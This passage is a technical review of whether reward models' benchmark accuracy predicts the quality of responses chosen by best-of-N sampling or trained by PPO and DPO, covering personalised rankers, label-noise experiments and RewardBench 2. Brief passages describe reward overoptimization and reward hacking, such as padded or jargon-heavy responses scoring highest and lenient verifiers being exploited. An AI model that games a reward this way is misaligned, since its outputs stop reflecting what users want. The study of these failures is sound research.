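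They tested Skywork-V2-8B, InternLM2-7B and two other 8B reward models, URM and ArmoRM. All four could read the user's history in the prompt. These are the shares for the best of the four at N = 64:

| Task | Dataset | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | News headlines | 4% |
| | Paper titles | 2% |
| | Tweets | 8% |
| Long answers | Arts | −5% |
| | Lifestyle | −5% |
| | Society | 0% |
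| Recommendations | Amazon | 23% |
| | Yelp | 6% |
| | Google | 11% |

The oracle's score was still rising at 64 responses on every dataset. The best general reward model captured at most 23% of the headroom, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. Even these figures overstate the reward models' performance, because "best" means whichever of the four scored highest on the test prompts.

A larger pool sometimes made the choice worse. Between N = 1 and N = 64, the ROUGE-L scores of InternLM2-7B's choices fell by 3.8 points on paper titles and 2.5 on tweets (on a 0-to-100 scale). If a reward model gives catchy titles higher scores and the researcher writes plain ones, 64 samples will usually include a catchier title than four would, so the chosen title may be less like the researcher's own.

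These reward models can do well at best-of-N on other tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 8B model's choices kept improving with N on five tasks where responses can be right or wrong. Perhaps the models do worse when choosing for a particular user because those candidates differ more in how well they suit the user than in whether they are correct.

### Easy pairs and close candidates

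The two responses in a benchmark pair often differ in general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some benchmark builders take the rejected response from a smaller model or insert errors into it. By contrast, 64 responses from one capable policy to one prompt are mostly fluent and on topic, and differ mainly in how well they fit the user.

Suppose reward model A is right on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of close ones, while B is right on 80% and 65%. On a benchmark where 80% of the pairs are easy and 20% are close, A's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and B's is 77%.

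| Reward model | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 77% | 65% |

If every pair in the pool is close, A in effect picks a response at random, so sampling 64 responses is no better than sampling one. B would choose better responses, but anyone comparing benchmark accuracies would have selected A.

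*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect of difficulty outside personalisation. When GPT-5 compared two chatbot responses directly, it chose the better one 66% of the time if they were close in quality and 94% of the time if they were far apart.

LaMP-QA is close to a real version of the example. Skywork-V2-8B and InternLM2-7B have accuracies of 66–75% on Personalized RewardBench, which uses the same questions, yet neither captured any headroom here. But each domain had only about 100 evaluation questions, and in the earlier best-of-16 test, selecting with either reward model did improve on the original policy. The 0.5B policy's responses may have differed more in general quality, which a general reward model could detect. ROUGE-L may also miss improvements that the rubric measures.

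### How much accuracy within the pool is worth

*Test-Time Personalization* provides a formula for the gain from best-of-N, which it tested with a 4B policy and up to 30 responses per prompt:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $U(N)$ is the expected quality of the chosen response, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of quality among the candidates, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality. The oracle has $\rho = 1$, so a reward model achieves roughly a fraction $\rho$ of the headroom.

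If reward and quality are also jointly normal, a standard result converts $\rho$ into accuracy on pairs from the pool:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

By this estimate, a reward model that captures 23% of the headroom has an accuracy of about 57% within the pool, and one that captures 4% has an accuracy of about 51%. Reward model B, with 65% accuracy, would capture about 45%. A few more points of accuracy on close pairs therefore increase the share captured a lot, but extra accuracy on easy pairs doesn't help if the pool contains no easy pairs.

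The estimate is rough because the formula assumes the same correlation across the whole range of quality. *Test-Time Personalization* notes that good responses are usually harder to tell apart, and best-of-N depends mostly on the ranking of those responses. Two of its reward models for news headlines had the same overall correlation with quality, 0.916, but one improved on random choice by 21% and the other, which had extra training on ordering the high-scoring candidates, by 39%.

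Landesberg's results fit the formula fairly well. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with quality overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Its choices captured 21% of the headroom, much closer to 0.27 than to 0.47. The overall correlation was higher largely because the scores also reflected which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help to choose between responses to one prompt.

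### A ranker trained on the policy's own candidates

If close candidates are the problem, training a reward model on them should help. For each training prompt, Ma, Zhang and Zhao sampled 64 responses from the policy and scored them with ROUGE-L. They then standardised the scores within each set of 64, so that the model would learn which response was best rather than which prompts were easy.

The ranker is a small neural network with 2.8 million parameters. Its inputs are the policy's internal representations of the query, the user's profile and the response, each a vector of 3,584 numbers, rather than the text itself. *HSRM* (2026) uses a similar design to choose between solutions to reasoning problems.

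The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset, leading the best of them by 1.0 to 4.8 points at N = 64. It was also faster, scoring 64 responses in 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds for an 8B reward model. The ranker's time assumes the system has kept the policy's internal representations. The implementation recomputed them, which made the ranker only about 18 times faster than the reward model.

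Ma, Zhang and Zhao also fine-tuned Skywork-V2-8B on the policy's candidates. It then captured 22–70% of the headroom, compared with 12–66% for a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model had captured little or none on most datasets, so neither its size nor its architecture was the main obstacle.

Fine-tuning, though, both exposed the model to close candidates and trained it on the metric later used to evaluate it. Training instead on people's choices between close candidates would separate the two effects.

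The training objective mattered much less. Six objectives, including Bradley-Terry on pairs from the pool, gave results within 1.2 points of each other on every dataset. Ordinary preference pairs can therefore work well if they come from the policy's own candidates.

*Test-Time Personalization* makes the remedy look less certain. Its separate reward models for each user captured 51–84% of the headroom, but a single shared model, also trained on the policy's candidates, did no better than random when choosing paper titles. Its rewards correlated negatively with quality on 46% of those prompts. Ma, Zhang and Zhao's ranker worked even though it is also shared between users. Standardising scores within each pool may have helped, and so may training on many more users than the 20 or 30 per task in *Test-Time Personalization*.

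A ranker trained this way may also need retraining when the policy changes. When *Test-Time Personalization* applied a reward model to candidates from a fine-tuned policy it hadn't been trained on, larger pools still helped, but not as much.

### Does the ranker use anything about the user?

On the recommendation datasets, where the same users appear repeatedly, Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared their ranker with six personalised methods. Each method got labelled pairs from up to eight of a user's earlier interactions, while the ranker got only a profile. These are the ROUGE-L scores at N = 64:

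| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.90 | 19.57 | 17.43 |
| Ranker | 26.41 | 19.06 | 16.85 |
| VPL | 26.28 | 19.16 | 16.97 |
| PAL | 25.96 | 19.02 | 16.14 |
| PReF | 25.98 | 17.91 | 15.26 |
| LoRe | 25.03 | 17.98 | 15.44 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.62 | 16.87 | 13.81 |

GPO, which takes the user's labelled examples as input when it scores a response, did best by about half a point. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user and uses a language model to judge the responses. It captured only 1–2% of the headroom.

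They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with another user's. This changed the score by at most 0.08 points for every trained method, including the ranker, so the user-specific part of these reward models contributed almost nothing to their selections. Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute this to the policy already having the user's profile as input, which means every candidate is personalised before selection begins.

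A less flattering possible explanation is that a ranker could score well on six of the nine datasets by learning how a language model writes, whoever the user is. The target users wrote the references only in the three datasets from LaMP, although the paper says they did so in all nine. The recommendation references come from *XRec* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 to turn users' reviews into explanations of at most 50 words. The LaMP-QA references are answers that a language model wrote to fit each user's rubric.

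The argument about easy and close pairs would still hold, since general reward models failed to separate similar responses. But the recommendation results are poor evidence that the ranker captures an individual's taste. Swapping users' profiles on the LaMP datasets, where the references are the users' own words, would be a better test.

### Steering with the ranker

Ma, Zhang and Zhao also used the ranker during decoding, which avoids generating 64 responses. When the policy is uncertain about the next token, their method computes which change to the policy's internal state would raise the ranker's score and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. Otherwise, it picks the policy's most probable token.

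On short texts and long answers, the steered responses were about as good as the ranker's choice from two to four samples. On recommendations, they were about as good as its choice from one or two. Results varied by dataset, with steering scoring 42.6 on tweets, above the 41.2 for best-of-64, but 13.6 on news headlines, below the 14.4 for a single sample.

The modest gains may not come from the ranker. The best-of-N candidates are random samples, whereas steered decoding mostly takes the most probable token, which could improve ROUGE-L by itself. The paper has no unsteered baseline that always takes the most probable token. The closest substitute is a setting that uses the ranker only when the policy is extremely uncertain, and it still scored 42.3 on tweets. The default setting, which uses the ranker far more often, scored higher on five datasets and lower on four, so there is little sign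 that steering helped.

### Word overlap as the judge

The ranker learned to predict ROUGE-L, and its choices were then scored with ROUGE-L. To test whether it had learned only that metric, Ma, Zhang and Zhao rescored the choices with BLEU. The ranker again beat the four general reward models on all nine datasets. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the same response scored best on both metrics in only 12–37% of pools. However, both metrics count words shared with the same reference, so BLEU has the same bias against good responses that use different words.

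In the embedding-based check in *Test-Time Personalization*, the per-user reward model still scored higher than random choice (39.2 vs. 37.2), which makes it less likely that the gain comes only from word matching. But this check also relies on a single reference.

The headroom has the same weakness. Even if a researcher liked all 64 suggested titles equally, the oracle would pick the one that shared the most words with the published title. The oracle's score would rise with N although no title was better than another. Some of the unused headroom may therefore reflect differences that the user wouldn't notice or care about. Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran no human study, so it isn't known whether users would prefer the oracle's choices, or the ranker's, to a random sample.

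## Reward models degraded on purpose: a setting where accuracy predicts

The personalised experiments used imperfect measures of response quality, such as word overlap, and compared reward models that differed in many ways at once. Wen and colleagues avoided both problems in a 2024 study of general reward models, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They degraded a reward model to different degrees and used one version as the true reward for judging the others. In this setting, accuracy predicted downstream performance fairly well, with a tau of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO.

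### Each reward model takes a turn as the truth

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The models differed only in the share of training pairs that had randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

They then treated one of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy was the share of test pairs that it ordered the same way as the true reward. They repeated this with each model as the true reward, which gave 10 × 9 = 90 combinations of true and proxy reward. The idea of replacing people with a reward model came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which required so many labels that collecting them from people would have cost too much.

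The test pairs came from RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety. For each of its 2,733 prompts, Wen and colleagues sampled 1,280 responses from the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. In a separate test they trained the policy with PPO, without a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

They measured the outcome with the *normalised drop ratio*:

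$$\text{NDR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{proxy}}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{true}}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*]}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\pi_0$ the original policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ the policies optimised with the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward averages 0.2 at the start, 1.0 after optimising with the true reward and 0.6 after optimising with the proxy, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means optimising with the proxy made the policy worse. Ma, Zhang and Zhao's share of headroom is the same ratio with ROUGE-L as the true reward.

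### How well accuracy predicted

The more accurate of two proxies gives the better result about 83% of the time when tau is 0.66, and about 73% of the time when it is 0.47. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, although their Spearman correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are well above those that Ma and colleagues call strong.

Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different drop ratios, and the ratios were more extreme with PPO than with best-of-N. Choosing the most accurate proxy was also less reliable than the taus might suggest. Wen and colleagues ranked the policies from each set of proxies, took 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy, and averaged the results. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for a random choice. These averages imply that the most accurate proxy gave the best policy for at most five of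 the ten true rewards with best-of-N, and at most four with PPO.

### What changed the correlation

For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results better when the test prompts came from the category being evaluated. Accuracy on code prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the drop ratio on code, but only 0.24 with the ratio on maths. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratio on maths. With PPO, matching the category didn't help consistently, and the correlation for maths was just 0.15 even with maths prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO, since they all train the same policy. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the correlation for PPO, but had less effect for best-of-N.

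Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses didn't consistently make it a better predictor of performance. For best-of-N, accuracy on these responses had a correlation of 0.64 with performance, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for responses from three other models and 0.75 for RewardBench's original responses. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation, 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original responses.

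This need not contradict Ma, Zhang and Zhao, whose general reward models failed at choosing among one policy's similar responses, because those models had learned from other kinds of preferences. Wen and colleagues' ten models all learned from the same pairs with different amounts of label noise, and a model trained on noisier labels is likely to be worse on any set of responses, whichever model wrote them.

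The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted performance best when the chosen response was of average rank and the rejected one ranked lower. For PPO, it predicted performance best when the chosen response ranked high and the rejected one was average.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random draws of two responses (about 0.04), so anyone who already has a large test set would gain little. With a fixed number of noisy human comparisons, extra responses per prompt helped best-of-N, though each added response soon helped less, and made no significant difference for PPO.

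### A noise model that links accuracy to gain

To explain why accuracy should predict performance at all, Wen and colleagues considered a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward has variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $n^2$, the important quantity is

$$d = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

Gao and colleagues showed that, under these assumptions, a response whose proxy reward is $c$ above average has an expected true reward $d \times c$ above average. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, $d$ is 0.5, so on average half of the apparent gain is real.

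However, $d$ is not the drop ratio, because the drop ratio compares the proxy's result with the true reward's result instead of with the proxy's own score. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws. Choosing by the true reward gains $s\,m_N$. Choosing by the proxy finds a proxy reward of $\sqrt{s^2+n^2}\,m_N$, of which the fraction $d$ is real. The drop ratio for best-of-N is therefore

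$$\text{NDR} = \frac{d\,\sqrt{s^2+n^2}\;m_N}{s\,m_N} = \sqrt{d}$$

This is also the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The result therefore agrees with the best-of-N formula from *Test-Time Personalization* and with a classical result on normal variables, restated in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020). $N$ cancels out, so sampling more responses doesn't change the share of the gain that the proxy retains.

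Accuracy depends on the same quantity. Wen and colleagues wrote it as an integral and solved it numerically. Putting $\sqrt{d}$ into the earlier conversion from correlation to accuracy gives a closed form, which their paper doesn't include:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

That conversion uses Greiner's relation between tau and the correlation of normal variables, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) describes.

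| Accuracy | Share of the proxy's apparent gain that is real ($d$) | Drop ratio for best-of-N ($\sqrt{d}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 67% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, but best-of-N still achieves 71% of what it would have achieved with the true reward (the drop ratio). At 67% accuracy, a quarter of the apparent gain is real and the drop ratio is 50%. An extra point of accuracy raises the drop ratio by about three points when accuracy is near 50%, but by only about one when it is near 90%.

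*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) derives the same result for best-of-N and treats the correlation as the rate at which computation converts into quality. A proxy with 75% accuracy would need about 100 responses to match the true reward's choice from 16, and one with 67% accuracy would need nearly 3,000.

If the noise model were exactly right, and accuracy and performance were measured without error, accuracy would rank the proxies perfectly by best-of-N performance. The noise model also predicts the same drop ratio when two reward models swap roles as truth and proxy, because their correlation stays the same. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry of this kind, so even their randomly damaged reward models don't fit the noise model completely.

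### Random errors and systematic ones

Random label flips come close to the ideal case. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and an experimenter flips 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the recorded comparisons, so it still leads, but by less. The more popular response keeps its lead in every pair as long as the experimenter flips fewer than half of the labels, so a reward model with unlimited data could learn the right order. With limited data, the flips make its estimates noisier but don't push them towards any particular kind of response.

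For reinforcement learning, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly shows that randomly inverting the test results for a whole group of responses, with a probability below 50%, leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. The paper stresses that this follows from its particular corruption rule and doesn't hold for faulty verifiers in general.

Errors that consistently favour some feature of a response are harder to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this distinction for human labels and argues that a reward model is likely to learn a bias that raters share. Length is a familiar example. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. That may work well on ordinary test pairs, but the highest-scoring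 of 1,280 responses may rank first because it is padded.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such errors by rewriting responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. Reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons across these five features, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. A slight imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause this. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time.

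Further training on examples that penalised these features reduced the conflict rate to 32.5%, while overall RewardBench performance stayed about the same. A reward model's systematic errors can therefore change noticeably without much change in its benchmark accuracy.

How much damage an error does in best-of-N depends on whether it affects the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as N grows when true quality has an upper limit:

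| Error in the reward | Quality of the chosen response as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal noise | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace noise, with somewhat more extreme errors | Levels off below the best possible |
| Student's t noise, with many more extreme errors | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal noise that is largest on bad responses | Can end below random choice |

A very high score can come from a very good response or from a very large error. With normal noise, huge errors are so rare that a good response is still the more likely explanation. With heavier tails, they are common enough that a high enough score is almost no evidence of quality. If bad responses have the noisiest rewards, the highest scores mostly belong to bad responses. In one simulation of this last case, the selected responses got worse at large N even though the reward model ordered 83% of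 pairs correctly. The normal noise model would predict a drop ratio of 0.86 for that accuracy.

Such failures were rare when Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. Only six of the 65 model-task pairs had top-scoring responses that were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the six involved InternLM2-7B, the best reward model in Ma and colleagues' personalised tests. Choosing one of 32 programs with this model, rather than at random, lowered the chance of getting a correct one by 17 percentage points.

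Accuracy identified the risky combinations well, about as well as a measure designed for the top scores, but Gui and colleagues calculated it on the same pools of responses that best-of-N chose from, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't do. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also found that ranking information predicted best-of-N results well. Some language model judges had a linear correlation of only about 0.12 with quality, yet achieved 0.74 of a perfect verifier's result with 32 candidates. Predictions based on rank correlation had a median error of 4.1%.

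Systematic errors can also harm training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), two runs with an overly lenient verifier ended with true rewards of 0.67 and 0.64, compared with 0.87 in the control runs. But some errors can help policy gradient training, so the direction of errors matters as well as their number.

Wen and colleagues saw signs of systematic error in their experiment. When the undamaged model supplied the true reward, that reward hardly fell as best-of-N optimised harder against the proxies, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the true reward came from a model trained on 15% flipped labels. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, as Gao and colleagues had pointed out when they saw similar declines. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the size of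 this effect to help design benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

### Why this design favours accuracy

The ten reward models differ mostly in how much random error they have, which accuracy measures well. But LoRe differs from VPL and MPU in architecture, number of parameters per user and reward scale, so two methods with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

Using a reward model as the truth also hides any bias that all ten share. If they all overrate long answers, neither accuracy nor the drop ratio counts a proxy's choice of a long answer as an error, because the "true" reward model overrates it too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may also favour the writing style of its own base model. Wen and colleagues built the policy and all ten reward models from the same base, so their experiment can't detect such a preference.

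The 90 pairs are also much less informative than 90 independent experiments. Two reward models agree equally often whichever one serves as the truth, so there are only 45 distinct accuracies, all from ten trained models. If the rankings were unrelated, tau would have a standard error of 0.07 with 90 independent items, but 0.25 with ten. Even with the larger standard error, a tau of 0.66 is unlikely to be due to chance, but this is less certain for 0.47. In a later comparison, Wen and colleagues reported PPO results for the same reward models, again without a penalty, and tau was 0.40.

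The correlation was much lower when the reward models differed in how much of the training data they had seen than when they differed in base model. A possible reason is that the models trained on different amounts of data had very similar accuracies, so there was little variation to correlate with performance. In a final experiment, each of a range of open-source reward models was used to pick the best of 32 responses to the prompts in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Responses picked by models with higher accuracy on RewardBench generally scored higher with a GPT-4o judge, but scores still fluctuated among models with similar accuracy.

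## General reward model benchmarks and training outcomes

The link between accuracy and performance is also weak for general reward models, but mostly when they train a policy by reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, accuracy on a good benchmark predicts performance fairly reliably.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had people judge the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

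Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original policy generated 16 responses, which the reward model ranked. The response ranked highest became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the ranking became the rejected response.

Frick and colleagues measured accuracy on 16,038 earlier comparisons from the same website:

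| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3 | 1172 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| Original policy | – | 1178 |

Of the metrics tested, accuracy predicted the Arena scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Several others, which measured whether a reward model could rank 20 well-known chatbots in the right order, had almost no correlation with those scores. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, suggests that accuracy suits tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, while rank correlation suits the evaluation of whole models.

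Kendall's tau, calculated from the table, is 0.53 across the nine models, just short of the 0.56 needed for significance at the 5% level. Much of this correlation comes from the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had built. Among the other seven, tau is 0.19.

The accuracy test also had an advantage in predicting the final votes, because its test pairs came from earlier votes on the same website and so probably reflect similar preferences. Voters there tended to prefer longer responses, and a baseline that picks the longer response agreed with 59.8% of the earlier votes, which makes it more accurate than three of the nine reward models.

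Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark that Wen and colleagues used in the label-flipping experiment, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked their nine models partly for doing well on RewardBench, so the models' RewardBench scores probably covered a narrow range. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark by then.

### Better at choosing, no better at training

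*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and compares its scores with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO training. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. None of the prompts overlap with the tests used to judge the policies, which makes this a fairer test than those of Frick and colleagues or Ma and colleagues, whose accuracy and outcome measures had a common source.

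In a best-of-N test, each of 113 reward models chose one of 16 responses per prompt, all sampled from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result of their chosen responses on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the more accurate reward model would also have the better average result in about 84% of pairs.

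The choice of policy helped produce the figure of 0.87. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had few differences in correctness to detect. Even the results on different tasks then stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to responses that differ clearly in correctness. The responses in Ma, Zhang and Zhao's personalised test differed mainly in how well they suited the user, and general reward models did badly on it.

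For PPO, they trained the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models, which fall into three groups:

- Nine are strong and match the policy. They come from the Tulu 3 8B family, and their training data included the kind of prompts that PPO used.
- Three match the policy but are poor on purpose, because Malik and colleagues trained them on swapped labels.
- Five don't match. Three come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two come from Tulu but learned only from a different preference dataset.

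These are the values of tau between accuracy and performance, calculated from the scores in their appendix:

| Reward models | Number | Tau, best-of-16 | Tau, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and matched | 9 | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| All matched | 12 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| All | 17 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

Among the five mismatched reward models, higher accuracy always went with better best-of-16 results and worse PPO results. Five models is a small sample, but the PPO ranking would exactly reverse the accuracy ranking by chance only once in 120 times.

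The Pearson correlation between accuracy and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but 0.21 without the one trained on swapped labels. That model scored 6.1% on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 38.0. Kendall's tau is less sensitive to such extremes because it uses only ranks, and this model ranks last on both measures.

### Range restriction

The nine strong, matched reward models have accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5%, a range of 18.7 points. The policies trained with them score between 59.5 and 60.7, a range of only 1.2 points. All nine policies score at least 5.4 points above the original policy's 54.1.

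The scores are so close that small chance differences in training can change the ranking. Two of the nine reward models share the same base model, data and listed training settings, yet their policies score 59.5 and 60.3, a difference equal to two thirds of the whole range. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several PPO settings for each reward model, which probably brought the scores closer together.

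A correlation usually shrinks when a sample covers only part of the range, an effect called *range restriction*. Suppose two measures have a correlation of $r$ over the full range, and a subset has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in the first measure. If the relationship is a straight line with the same noise throughout, the correlation in the subset is

$$r_{\text{subset}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

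Across all 12 matched reward models, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and PPO results is 0.88. Among the nine strong models, it is −0.26. Their accuracy scores have about 31% of the spread of the full set, but the standard range-restriction formula predicts that this would lower the correlation only to about 0.50.

Chance could account for some of that difference, but the relationship also isn't linear. PPO results rise steeply as reward models improve from very poor to decent, then level off. Best-of-16 results don't level off over the same range. They run from 48.0 to 53.8 across the nine reward models, with a tau of 0.47. Restricted accuracy is therefore only part of the explanation, and the plateau in PPO matters more.

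Outside language, more accurate reward models do not always produce better policies either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models on 12 simulated control tasks. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained with them performed about equally well.

A tau near zero is less worrying when the policies perform about equally well, because the choice of reward model then hardly matters. The small differences are also partly why the ranking is unpredictable. Picking the most accurate of the nine matched reward models would give a policy scoring 59.8, only 0.9 points below the best. Similarly, on Pref-LaMP, Global RM and LoRe led to almost identical ROUGE scores.

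### A shared base model

Choosing the most accurate of the 17 reward models would have been a much worse mistake. That model scores 72.6% on RewardBench 2 and gives the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But the policy trained with it scores 54.5, only 0.4 points above its starting score of 54.1 and 6.2 points below the best policy.

The most accurate reward model is built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as are the next two, and policies trained with those two score only 55.8 and 56.4. A matched reward model with an accuracy of just 49.8% produced a policy that scores 60.2. Policies trained with the two reward models that had the right base but learned from different prompts score 57.0 and 58.5. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original policy.

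The mismatch is subtle, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text generated by their own base model or its relatives. But that finding comes from comparing responses from different models, whereas in PPO every response comes from the same policy, so it doesn't explain the damage by itself.

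The evidence for a base-model effect is also limited, since it comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, two of which have the same listed recipe. Still, a possible loss of five points is enough reason to check for the effect. Malik and colleagues advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

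Using reward models and a policy from different model families may also have affected the PPO test on Personalized RewardBench, where several training runs seem to have collapsed. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model, and none of the six reward models came from that family. This mismatch wouldn't explain Rezk and colleagues' results, because their reward models and policies came from the same families.

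### Pooling different model sizes

DPO makes it possible to study accuracy without a separate reward model, because the policy contains one implicitly. If training has raised a response's probability relative to the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the response has a high *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

One might expect the accuracy of this reward to predict performance especially well, since the reward model and the policy are the same network.

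Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether reward accuracy predicts summary quality on TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of $\beta$, and measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. DPO and SLiC showed little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were more accurate and also wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

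An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Model size | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60, 61, 62, 63 | 32, 34, 31, 33 |
| Large | 66, 67, 68, 69 | 52, 54, 51, 53 |

Within each model size, three pairs are concordant and three discordant, so tau is zero. But all 16 comparisons between a small model and a large one are concordant. Pooling the eight models gives 22 concordant pairs and 6 discordant ones, for a tau of 0.57. Accuracy would still not help someone choose settings for the large model.

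Pooling can also hide a relationship. In Malik and colleagues' data, tau for PPO is 0.32 among the 12 matched reward models, but adding the five mismatched ones lowers it to −0.12. The mismatched models are mostly more accurate but train worse policies, so 43 of the 60 comparisons between the two groups are discordant.

Rezk and colleagues avoided the problem Rafailov and colleagues found by calculating their correlations separately for each policy size, but they pooled global and personalised reward models, which differ in much more than accuracy.

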